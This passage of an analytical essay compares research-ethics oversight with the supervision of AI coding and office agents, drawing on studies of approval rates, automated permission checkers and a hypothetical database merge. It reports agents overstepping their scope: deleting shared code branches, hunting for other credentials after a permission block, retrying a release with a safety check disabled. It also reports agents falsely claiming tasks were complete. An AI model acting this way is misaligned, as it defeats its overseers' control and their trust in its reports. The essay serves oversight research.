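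The same caution makes less sense when the extra deaths are among people taking the drug. If 27 of the first 40 deaths were in the drug group, the O'Brien–Fleming rule would let the trial continue, but many committees would be uneasy about giving anyone another dose. Trials therefore often require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. This causes more false alarms, so researchers will sometimes abandon a drug that would have helped future patients. But participants did not agree to keep taking a drug that appears to be killing people while researchers wait for conclusive proof.

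Committees usually treat these rules as guidelines, because they also have to consider side effects, missing data and results from other trials. The rules are little use in a first trial with six or eight volunteers, because the numbers are too small. These trials need a simpler rule, such as pausing after any severe reaction until someone outside the team has reviewed it.

### Objecting beforehand or stopping midway

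It is generally better to object to a study before it starts than to stop it midway. The 2025 orders allow a direct comparison, because they also halted an HIV vaccine trial in Africa that was about to enrol its first participants. NPR's *The near death -- and last-minute reprieve -- of a trial* (2026) describes the team's distress. Penny Moore, a virologist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that a trial takes many months to prepare, and that "you can shut it down almost immediately". The team lost time and money, but unlike the women in the ring trial, nobody needed urgent care, because nobody had received the vaccine.

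The case for objecting early is strongest when the fault is visible in the plan. In February 2026, the World Health Organization criticised a US-funded trial in Guinea-Bissau that would have withheld the hepatitis B vaccine from some newborns for six weeks. The organisation thought this would expose them to "serious and potentially irreversible harm", according to CIDRAP's *Guinea-Bissau officials stop CDC-funded hepatitis B vaccine trial*. The objection didn't depend on any results, so there was no reason to wait until babies had taken part.

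The claim is weaker when only running the study can reveal the decisive information. Before the heart trial began, the obvious objection would have been to giving some patients a placebo, since many doctors believed the drugs protected them. If a board had refused the trial for that reason, doctors would have gone on prescribing two drugs that were killing people, so approving the trial and stopping it midway was much better than never starting it.

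The claim also does not justify continuing a study just because an objection came late. Once the first man in Rennes was in hospital, the decision to give the next dose should have depended only on whether it was safe, even if someone should have questioned the dose months earlier. Money and effort already spent should not affect the decision to continue, although a board can fairly consider that stopping early may leave the research question unanswered and so waste what participants have contributed.

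A plan written in advance makes stopping less harmful. Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad want boards to confirm before approval that a study has enough money to finish. If a board makes an exception, they want it to be certain beforehand that there is enough money for an orderly close-out, and to let researchers enrol only as many people at a time as they can afford to see through the study. They found that such checks are rare. Only two of the 20 institutions they sampled from the 100 with the most NIH funding mentioned adequate funding as something the board would consider.

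Their example of a private sponsor is the Swiss drug company Roche, which ended a trial in children with a rare genetic disorder after seven had enrolled and some had taken the drug. The company said its reasons were financial. A board could have asked the company to commit to finishing the trial, but a single hospital has little power to insist because the sponsor can take the trial elsewhere.

A funding check would not have flagged the studies affected by the 2025 orders, since Fernandez Lynch and Mohammad would generally accept a federal grant as reliable proof of funding. A close-out reserve held by the institution would have helped, and the ring researchers in effect had to improvise one. But reserves tie up money that could pay for research, a heavier burden for a student's interview study than for a drug company. The amount should therefore depend on what participants would need if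 the study ended tomorrow, which for many interview studies is only an email.

The plan should also specify what would trigger a stop. *Feasibility of Detecting Fluorescent Marking Clip with Novel Fluorescence Detection System*, a Japanese study of a device for stomach and oesophageal surgery, requires the lead researcher to consider suspending the study if the risks turn out to outweigh the benefits, or if new information undermines the study's ethics or science. If the researcher decides to suspend it, they must notify the review board and the health minister within 10 days, promptly tell current participants and arrange safety checks for them. However, the decision is left to the lead researcher, and the study sets no numerical threshold that would force a suspension.

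A numerical trigger is harder to explain away because the researchers agree to it before they know whose results will set it off. It can still fail if only the researchers are watching for it. According to the FDA, this happened with the halting rule in Jesse Gelsinger's trial. Someone outside the team has to receive the relevant results before the team doses the next participant, and have the authority to stop the trial.

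## How are AI agent tasks approved and checked today?

Users can set general limits on what an AI agent may do, approve a plan for a particular task, and answer requests for permission while the agent works. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from software development, where agents were heavily used early. In 2026 developers increasingly let agents act without asking about each step, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made that the default for many of its customers.

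### What the user approves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the safety features of agents on the market, lists the controls on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, Claude Code could read files but needed the user's approval to edit them or run commands. Users could also stop it at any time, or define a sandbox, an enclosed area of the computer where it could work without asking.

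A task plan is closer to a study protocol. In *MarkovSim* (2026), a system for engineering simulations, an engineer and a planning agent write the plan together. They divide the work into stages, each with a defined product, and divide each stage into steps, each with one objective. The engineer can catch an unsuitable modelling choice before approving the plan, and nothing runs until then. The plan doesn't contain the code, which another agent writes later. If the approach doesn't work, the engineer and the planning agent revise the plan together.

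An approval can also have limits precise enough for software to enforce. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that needs only one approval for a series of experiments. The operator sees which samples the agent may use, the objective, the method, and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. After the operator clicks "Approve", software checks each experiment against those limits before it runs. If the operator refuses, the agent can revise the proposal and ask again. The software can reliably detect a sample that isn't on the list, but it is less able to detect that the agent misunderstood the operator, because the agent writes the objective based on the operator's message. The operator therefore needs to read the objective most carefully.

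Many agents instead request approval for single actions, which can be useful or annoying. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) examines the experiences of people using OpenClaw, an agent they run on their own computers. One user had a single rule for the agent's outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise let it work. This rule was sensible because the user could correct a draft but not a message that had already been received. Other users complained that the agent asked again about steps they had already approved. One ran it on a machine without a screen, where the requests never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open elsewhere to authorise each step.

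### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 did so daily. The researchers identified four forms of oversight:

- prior control, such as standing instructions or a list of things the agent may never delete
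- joint planning, in which the developer and the agent agree on an approach and divide the task into small pieces
- live monitoring of the agent's actions and stated reasoning
- later review of the finished work.

Developers differed in how much they controlled their agents in advance. Some spent a long time configuring them, while others accepted the default settings. Several felt that they had little control either way. One used an agent that another team had set up and didn't know who had chosen the underlying model.

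In joint planning, the main difficulty was knowing how much to spell out. Experienced programmers take requirements such as security and ease of maintenance for granted, but an agent may ignore them unless someone mentions them. One developer's example was a request for a journey with a break at a particular stop. An agent may write code for exactly that journey, while a good programmer would also let the user choose the length of the break.

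The developers rarely monitored agents live, and those who did mostly glanced at the record. Correcting a mistake midway often failed. One developer found that the agent didn't get back on track even when given the right information, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

They relied most on later review, which was slow because they hadn't written the code. They also had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

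To save time, developers took shortcuts. Several checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had done what the plan said. A review board would make the same mistake if it judged a study's conduct by rereading the protocol. Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations by people with too much to check, rather than laziness, which seems fair but doesn't make the shortcuts reliable.

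The study is small, and 12 of its 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The four categories also partly result from asking developers what they did before, during and after a task. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, which probably explains why they seldom monitored the agents live. The findings may not apply to agents that work for hours.

### How often people refuse

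Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

A 97% acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably for harmless, routine commands. Users may also reject a plan for reasons other than safety, such as preferring another design. Still, the gap suggests that people read plans more attentively than single requests. A plan usually arrives before the work starts, while the user is thinking about the task, but a permission request may come after many other interruptions.

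Users often object after the agent has finished. In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann and colleagues studied real users' coding sessions. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. But after about 46% of prompts, users pushed back once the agent had completed its turn. Late correction takes a programmer some extra time if the code is still on their own machine, but it is a poor safeguard for an agent that makes payments.

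*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 Anthropic study, found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they tend to stop reviewing each action and step in only when needed. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

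One explanation is that people who approve every action don't need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Experienced users may also be better at noticing when something is going wrong. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, includes Anthropic's caveat that Claude Code asked about each action by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their taste rather than because they had come to trust it more.

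Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger in a permission request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. They then gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that uses another AI model to approve or block actions. Anthropic published the totals and the number of cases in which only one of the two refused, so readers can calculate the rest.

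| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers also became less careful over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't fully explain why dangerous commands got through, since most did even at the start.

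The testers may have been less careful than usual because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing at stake, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic designed and paid for the study and sells the product that the results favour, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the refusal rate was only 13.6%, so manual approval would look unreliable even if the true rate were much higher.

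### Letting another model approve

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It kept the mode optional for large organisations at first, so that their administrators could review the change. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on those plans.

Auto mode allows some actions without a check, such as reading files or editing them within the project, because the user can review and undo those edits later. A second model checks riskier actions before they run. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, it returns a reason, and the agent tries to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the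 agent has to stop and prompt the user. If no user is available, the software ends the session.

The check exists because agents sometimes go further than the user intended. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, which includes these:

- A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated copies of a project's code. The agent deleted copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones.
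- An agent lacked permission for a step and, without asking, searched the computer for other credentials it could use.
- A user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.
- A safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, so the agent tried again with the check turned off.

Each of these incidents began with a reasonable request. A person who approved the task in advance wouldn't have seen the problem, because the user hadn't specified which branches, credentials or job the agent could touch.

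Auto mode can make the same mistake about scope. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to the code), and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the model treated that approval as covering the new one. Among 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

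Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because they cover only flagged sessions. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

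Whether auto mode improves safety depends on how a person would otherwise handle approvals. It is clearly safer than turning off all checks, and probably safer than approving requests without reading them. Anthropic says it may be worse than carefully examining each action, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When an agent should raise concerns

AI developers also give their models guidance on when to object. In its constitution (2026), the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task where possible, instead of abandoning it partway. Its reason is that incomplete actions can do more harm than either finishing the task or never starting it. For example, an agent that stops while moving customer records to a new database may leave the company with two incomplete sets.

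This works for doubts an agent can have at the outset. For doubts that come up later, Anthropic advises Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because that is usually when pausing for confirmation is most worthwhile. Stopping a long task to wait for an answer can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask questions while continuing other work and to keep its choices reversible.

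OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, puts more emphasis on agreeing limits. Under the September 2025 version, models must stay within a "scope of autonomy" agreed with the user, which covers what they may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when they should pause for approval. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, a measurable condition after which the agent must stop, even if nothing appears to be wrong, unless an authorised person renews its permission. This resembles the expiry date on a review board's approval.

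These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may not always comply. In the incidents from Anthropic's log, agents continued when they should have asked, although the company had trained them to avoid this.

### Deciding in advance when to call a person back

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should do more of their oversight before an agent starts. If someone has to approve every action, there is little point in using an agent. If someone only looks for patterns afterwards, they may notice harm too late to prevent it. The authors therefore want the person in charge to write what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

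- the purposes of the work, and which takes priority if they conflict
- the actions, tools and data the agent may and may not use
- the values and commitments that should guide it when the rules don't settle a question
- the conditions under which it must hand control back to a person.

The last item connects advance approval with supervision during the work. The person who sets the limits also decides beforehand what will bring a human back, which might be that the agent is too uncertain, the situation is new, the stakes are high, or the agent's actions are gradually drifting in a direction nobody intended. After each run, that person examines what happened and revises the agenda, much as researchers amend a protocol.

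Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, processing dozens of messages an hour. It declines some meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a full calendar. After a week, most of its refusals have gone to students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers supervising students one of her most important duties and would never have agreed to this pattern, but she wouldn't have objected to any single refusal.

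A condition that counted refusals to students would have alerted her, but she would have had to think of it first. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything in advance, so they want the agenda to change as people learn from each run. That works well if the first mistakes are small. The leader can apologise to a few students and add a rule, but a new rule can't restore a company's records after an agent has deleted the only copy.

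Under this proposal, the person in charge must answer for what the agent does even if they weren't at fault, because they could have taken precautions. The proposal treats this as separate from blame. It would at least prevent a manager from avoiding responsibility by saying that nobody could have been expected to watch every step.

The data on approvals support their claim that people can't usefully check every action. The alternative has less support because it is an untested philosophical proposal. It also depends on something reliably noticing that a condition has been met. Software can easily count three blocked actions, but recognising a new situation or an uncertain judgement is harder and may depend on the agent itself. One developer in the interview study thought that about 10% of the time the agent was wrong about why it had done something, and that it was very confident in those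 cases.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research up to August 2026 and found a similar gap. The evidence that agents could act on more kinds of systems was stronger than the evidence that they stayed within their authority, recovered from mistakes or completed tasks dependably. They warn that a button that lets a person take over is not proof of effective control. They recommend widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence that it works within limits and that people can detect and repair its failures.

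The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Baum and colleagues think the kind they propose could arguably satisfy that requirement. However, the Act doesn't define agents, and Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, noted in April that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on them. It is also unresolved how much an agent's behaviour must change to count as a "substantial modification" of the system. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts.

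### Checking changes during the work

An agent may stay within its permissions and still make decisions that depart from the plan in ways that matter to the user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI models can identify such decisions in the record of an agent's work. They gave eight models 300 examples built from software projects, 100 for each of three tests.

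In one test, the models had to find requirements that someone had removed from a project's description but that the code still followed. In another, the researchers made 500 changes to the code that contradicted its documentation, and confirmed that the existing tests still passed. For instance, a program that should give credit only for an exact answer might now accept a similar one. The models scored between 0.13 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they understood the changes. This is a problem for developers who rely on passing tests, and it suggests that a second model won't always notice what the tests miss.

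The third test used 100 real sessions from *SWE-chat*, which the researchers cut off just before the user objected. The models had to identify the decision that the user was about to question. They scored between 0.26 and 0.51 for agreement with a reference answer that people had reviewed. Longer records were harder. On average, three of the models found at least one key piece of evidence in 67% of cases for the shortest third of records and 42% for the longest third.

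Sun and colleagues then tried sorting the record first, so that each agent action appeared next to the request that led to it and the response that followed. This improved the scores of seven of the eight models on the third test, though the best score was still only 0.52. Two other AI models assigned these scores, so small differences may not mean much.

The researchers also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had it review its own work for important choices that the plan had left open, changes to the plan that might need further checks or the user's approval, and conclusions that the evidence didn't support. They ran it on five research tasks adapted from problems that others had documented. Codex told the user about the main problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them.

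In one task, the agent switched to a backup method after a failure, which changed how the experiment was randomised. The change was found in review and reported to the user, and the original randomisation was restored. In another, the plan didn't say whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases that a system finds) mattered more, so the agent asked, and the user chose accuracy. Settling this took one message, while a wrong guess could have meant repeating the experiment.

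Five cases with known problems can't show how often the reviews would miss something in ordinary work. The reviews also leave the agent to judge which of its own changes matter enough to mention. Researchers similarly decide which deviations from a protocol to report, but a separate program can keep a full record of what an agent did, so someone else can check.

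## Which parts of the research model fit AI agents, and which do not?

When researchers run into something their protocol didn't cover, they have rules about whether to stop, whom to tell and what they may change. People who supervise AI agents need answers to the same questions. An invented office task helps show which research rules would give them usable answers.

### A database merge that turns up health complaints

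A company that sells cleaning products has bought a smaller rival and wants to merge their customer databases. An operations manager gives the job to an AI agent. The agent's plan is to copy all 85,000 customer records into a new database in batches of 50, and to email about 300 customers whose records conflict, quoting both versions and asking which is right. The manager expects the conflicts to be about old addresses, and she approves the plan. The job comes to 2,000 actions (1,700 batches and 300 emails), and the agent starts at nine.

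By 10:40 the agent has copied 40,000 records and sent 120 emails. To work out which of two addresses is newer, it reads the notes that the rival's phone staff typed during calls. One customer had told them that an oven spray set off her asthma. The agent searches the rest of the notes and finds 60 health complaints, some in records it has already copied.

The notes contain private medical information that sales staff will soon be able to open and that the emails may quote. The oven spray is also still on sale and may be hurting people.

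Whether the agent was within its scope depends on how the manager wrote the approval. The plan covered "all customer records", so read literally, it allowed the agent to copy the notes. But the manager never considered medical information when she approved it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on the design of approval requests, points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Copying a batch with a medical note in it looks the same as copying any other batch, so judging it requires knowing what the notes contain and who can read the new database.

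Better preparation could have caught this. Nannini and colleagues think a company that provides an agent should first list the agent's external actions, the data that flows through it, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Such a list would have included the notes, and one question to the phone staff would probably have revealed the rest.

Whether a scope lists what is banned or what is allowed also matters. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash, a tool that lets people set limits for an agent in ordinary language. Some users wrote bans, such as never opening files outside a certain folder, and others listed what the agent could do, such as emailing only addresses at one company. A ban on copying medical information would have worked only if the manager had thought of it, while a list of permitted columns (name, address, email, phone number and orders) would have kept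 the notes out even though nobody had thought about health.

The agent could now leave the notes behind, put them in a restricted part of the new database, or copy them as planned and keep them out of the emails. Each option changes the plan, so under the research rule the agent would need approval even to leave the notes behind, which is the most cautious option. That seems excessive, but the complaints team may rely on the notes, and they will disappear if someone switches off the old database on Friday. The manager can approve a temporary omission in a minute. The company's data protection officer should make the bigger decision of whether to put medical information in a new database.

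If the manager refuses to let the agent copy the notes, she should explain why. Otherwise, the agent may get the same information from recordings of the calls. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recognises that finding another way to do a task is often useful. But users can see this as overreach if they objected to the purpose of the action, not just the specific permission.

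Of the two problems, only the exposure of the notes meets all three parts of OHRP's test. The plan did not mention medical information, the agent's copying and emailing caused the exposure, and customers face a greater risk than the manager knew about. The exposure would meet the test even if nobody had opened the notes yet.

The asthma fails the test because the merge didn't cause it, although it may be the more urgent problem. Medical researchers make separate arrangements for "incidental findings", such as a tumour on a healthy volunteer's brain scan. An agent that reads a company's files will see much that is unrelated to its task, so its instructions should include reporting signs of danger to the person in charge, whatever the cause.

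The agent may act before getting approval only to remove an immediate hazard. It should stop emailing at once, because if two people in a household share an address, the next email could show one of them the other's medical complaint, and nobody can take it back. Copying is less urgent if staff can't open the new database until the evening. If they already can, the agent may hide the notes, because the manager can restore them in seconds.

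The agent should not delete the notes, warn customers about the spray or contact a regulator. Those steps are hard to reverse, and the evidence is 60 unverified complaints that have been in the files for some time. A person can look at them within the hour.

The agent then sends the manager one message that explains what it found, what it has stopped, how far it got and what it needs her to decide. She tells the data protection officer about the notes and the product safety team about the spray. Someone also has to search the 120 emails already sent. Suppose two of them quoted a health complaint. The manager had approved emails that quoted the whole record, so the harm came from following the plan, as in the TGN1412 trial. The company owes the customers an explanation, and if the breach puts them at risk, EU law requires it to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

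That leaves a database with fewer than half the records. Customers are still changing their addresses in the old databases, and some are replying to the emails. If everyone stops, staff won't know which copy to trust. The old databases should remain in use until someone has checked the new one, and a named person should deal with the replies. The agent should record the last batch it completed, so it can either undo its work or finish without the notes.

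Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in a report on managing the risks of agents, and describe a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into chunks that people can reverse as a unit. That would work for the 800 batches but not for the 120 emails.

### Devices that transfer

The merge suggests that seven devices from research would be useful for agents.

| Device | Research version | In the merge |
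|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Protocol | The columns that the agent may copy and the customers it may email |
| Re-approval of material changes | Amendment | The manager decides whether to leave the notes out, and the data protection officer decides whether to copy them |
| Log of deviations | Deviation reports | Software records every action that differs from the plan, including those the agent considers harmless |
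| Triggers for a pause | Stopping rules | A medical term in an email, or more than 400 conflicts when the manager expected 300 |
| Approval that expires | Renewal date | The agent's access ends at 6 p.m. or after 2,200 actions, whichever comes first |
| Separate checker | Site monitors and data monitoring committees | A program that the agent can't alter counts the records and searches the emails |
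| Wind-down plan | Orderly close-out | The old databases stay in use, and someone answers customers' replies |

A change in an agent's task is material if it affects who sees information, whom the agent contacts, or whether anyone can undo the result. By that standard, copying in batches of 40 instead of 50 isn't material, but adding a column is. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) observes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context, so the manager can't settle every such question at the start.

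The checker has to compare what the agent did with what the approver saw, because the two can differ. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a program's set-up script. A user who approves this routine-looking request authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, in Jesse Gelsinger's trial, the consent form he signed was not the version that a federal committee had seen.

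Singapore's guidance, which Bengio and colleagues summarise, suggests asking for a person's approval in four cases: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. The agent also has to stop until someone responds. The merge agent does about nine actions a minute, so if it sends a message and carries on while the manager is in a meeting for 40 minutes, it will do another 370 before she reads the message. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring this kind of handover, including how long a person takes to respond and gain proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime.

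Expiry may work better for agents than for researchers, because researchers can break the rule and carry on after an approval lapses. Bengio and colleagues want agents to have credentials that cover limited purposes, last a limited time and cannot be passed on. An agent can't use an expired credential, though it might look for others, as one of Anthropic's agents did. Access that expires during a merge can also leave the data inconsistent, so whoever winds the task down needs separate access that hasn't expired.

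### Minutes instead of months

A yearly review is no use for a task that takes a few hours. Boards can also tie a review to enrolment, for example after the fifth participant, and this suits agents better. The manager could have the agent process a few records and then wait while she checks the results, much as researchers now often dose one volunteer first in a risky trial.

How much a small first batch would reveal depends on how rare the problem is. If the 60 health complaints are scattered at random among the 85,000 records, the first 250 records have only a 16% chance of including one. The chance rises to 97% for the first 5,000, but then somebody or something has to read 5,000 records. A small first batch is good for finding faults that affect every record, such as a badly written email, but will probably miss rare ones.

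The manager can't watch every action instead. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks*, only three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accept that risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

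An automated checker that interrupts the manager only when something looks wrong would help, but it would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, 2,000 actions would produce about 20 false alarms, or one every 11 minutes. If each takes two minutes to resolve, the manager loses 40 minutes of her morning. If the task also includes four real problems and the checker finds them all, five out of six alarms are still false. With ten such agents, she would get about 200 false alarms, nearly one a minute, and would probably stop reading them.

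A 1% false alarm rate could also trigger a limit on the number of alarms, such as auto mode's limit of 20 blocked actions in a session. If the errors are independent, a little over half of all 2,000-action tasks would reach that limit with nothing wrong. Auto mode's measured rate, 0.4% for Anthropic's own staff, would cause about eight false alarms in a task of that length.

The manager can reduce the number of false alarms by having the checker interrupt her only about irreversible actions. In the merge, these are the 300 emails, so she would expect three false alarms. Software can check the 1,700 batches afterwards and give her a single list.

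According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), screening by risk is the only approach said to both spare users' attention and keep security high, but no commercial product had adopted it. Auto mode partly implements it. However, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) argues that commercial agents often make users choose between constant permission requests and an AI reviewer they have little or no control over. The manager might know that the emails matter more than the batches but have no way to tell the reviewer.

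### Checking and reporting

Agents are much easier to monitor than researchers because software can record everything they do. A board depends mostly on what the researchers tell it, and site visits are expensive. A program can search all 120 of the agent's emails in seconds, so nobody has to rely on a sample. Most of the difficulties that monitors had in Mumbai and Uganda would not arise if the log is complete and someone acts on it.

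The log of the merge will include the medical notes, so it needs the same protection as the database. A log is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Anthropic research cited by Bengio and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the reasoning behind its answer.

The agent does the work and, unless someone arranges otherwise, is also the only one reporting on it. The researcher in Ellen Roche's study was in a similar position when he judged the first volunteer's cough himself. Agents' reports can be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and others in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. If the merge agent reports that it has copied 85,000 records, someone should count the copied records.

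Bengio and colleagues therefore want the monitoring to run independently of the agent. A simple counting program is fairly independent because it works completely differently. A second AI model may be less independent, especially if the same company trained both, because it may misunderstand the manager's instructions in the same way. Such shared misunderstandings could matter most for scope, where auto mode's misses often involved wrongly concluding that the user had consented.

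The person who approves the task may not be independent either. The manager wants the merge finished by Friday, and a careful review could delay it. Research boards have a milder form of this problem. IFP, a US think tank that wants researchers to have a choice of boards, points out that university boards belong to institutions that employ the researchers and depend on their grants. In the Gelsinger case, the lead researcher had a large financial interest in a company that could profit from the trial, and the university had waived parts of its policy on such conflicts.

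Still, a person who approves an agent's work on their own files doesn't need a board, because although they want the result, they also bear the loss if the agent deletes something. In the merge, the customers bear the loss and have no say. Independent review is therefore most valuable when a mistake would hurt someone other than the approver. For the merge, a colleague with no stake in the Friday deadline could read the email template before the agent sends anything.

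A company can also test whether its approvers are paying attention. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy says. It suggests tracking how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also suggests sending them proposals with a deliberate error, and having software block the action if they approve it. GAO used the same idea when it sent three boards a protocol for a fictitious device.

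### Delay, formality and low-risk tasks

Most of this review would be unnecessary for an agent that renames holiday photos or summarises a report. Such tasks have no participants, and the user can fix a mistake quickly. Critics of research ethics review would add that such systems tend to spread to tasks that don't need them.

IFP gives a good example of slow approval, a rare-disease study that used only stored samples. Such studies normally get the lightest review, but this one took two and a half years to approve. The university made the researchers use an employee who wrote applications for them, and the first draft alone took six months. IFP found no serious ethical concern behind the delay.

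IFP, drawing on the sociologist Sarah Babb, blames such delays largely on fear. After the deaths and scandals of the late 1990s, federal inspectors suspended research at major universities, often focusing on small paperwork errors. Universities then hired staff to manage the paperwork, which gradually displaced ethical judgement. Companies could easily react the same way after a public accident with an agent. If approval took a week, using an agent for a morning's job would be pointless, and employees might run agents without telling anyone.

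Review can be proportionate to risk, as research rules already try to make it. For example, the agent could practise the merge on a copy of the databases without any approval. The manager could approve copying names and addresses, a colleague could read the email template, and the data protection officer could decide about medical notes. Only the decision about medical notes should take more than a few minutes. Eto, Miller, Lifson and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for research on AI in healthcare, where the amount of oversight would depend on how far a project has developed and how much it could affect people.

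A trial of flu vaccines also offers some evidence that research review can become faster without losing its authority. Hospitals that handed their review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 for the others, according to IFP. Some of the hospitals using the central board still repeated parts of the review, which suggests that institutions find it hard to give up a check even after agreeing to.

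Scaling depends on someone sorting the tasks correctly and quickly, and the study of stored samples was delayed even though the rules allowed a light review. Agents' tasks may be easier to sort, because software can immediately detect whether an action sends a message or changes the only copy of a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether an action can be undone, and asking for stronger confirmation if it can't.

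The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a sorting system would probably have placed the merge in a low category because it looked like routine office work. Its category has to rise when a trigger reveals something new. In research, the duty to report unanticipated problems does this even for a study that went through expedited review. An agent that passes a light check at nine therefore still needs the pause at 10:40.

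### Proposals for AI review boards

Several people have proposed review boards for AI, most of which would judge something larger than a single task. *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, a 2021 article from the engineering association IEEE, describes a proposal by Reid Blackman in *Harvard Business Review*. A company would set up a board of engineers, lawyers, ethicists, specialists in the relevant field and at least one outsider to review products and research projects, preferably before work starts. The board would use its past decisions as precedents, and the company would decide whether it could reject a project outright. IEEE thinks a board with more authority is likely to reduce risk more.

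*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) studied boards of this kind inside organisations, because earlier proposals had discussed membership and meetings but were not based on observing a board at work. It predicts that such boards will be easiest to set up in industries such as finance, where firms already have formal ways to manage the risks of their models. Both works overstate the evidence when they describe research boards as proven to protect people.

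Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want institutions to be able to veto military uses of AI research, and cite research boards as a precedent. The veto would cover how others use or distribute the work, not what researchers study or publish. They argue that an ethics process without the power to refuse can make matters worse, because people treat completing the paperwork as fulfilling their responsibility. The Zurich committee's unenforceable advice about Reddit's rules supports their concern. Their mathematical model adds little, since it assumes that a veto is always enforced.

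*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) considers research boards, including their periodic reviews, as a partial model for protecting AI systems themselves, in case the systems' interests matter morally. In the merge, that would mean asking how the agent is treated, whereas the concern here is for the customers.

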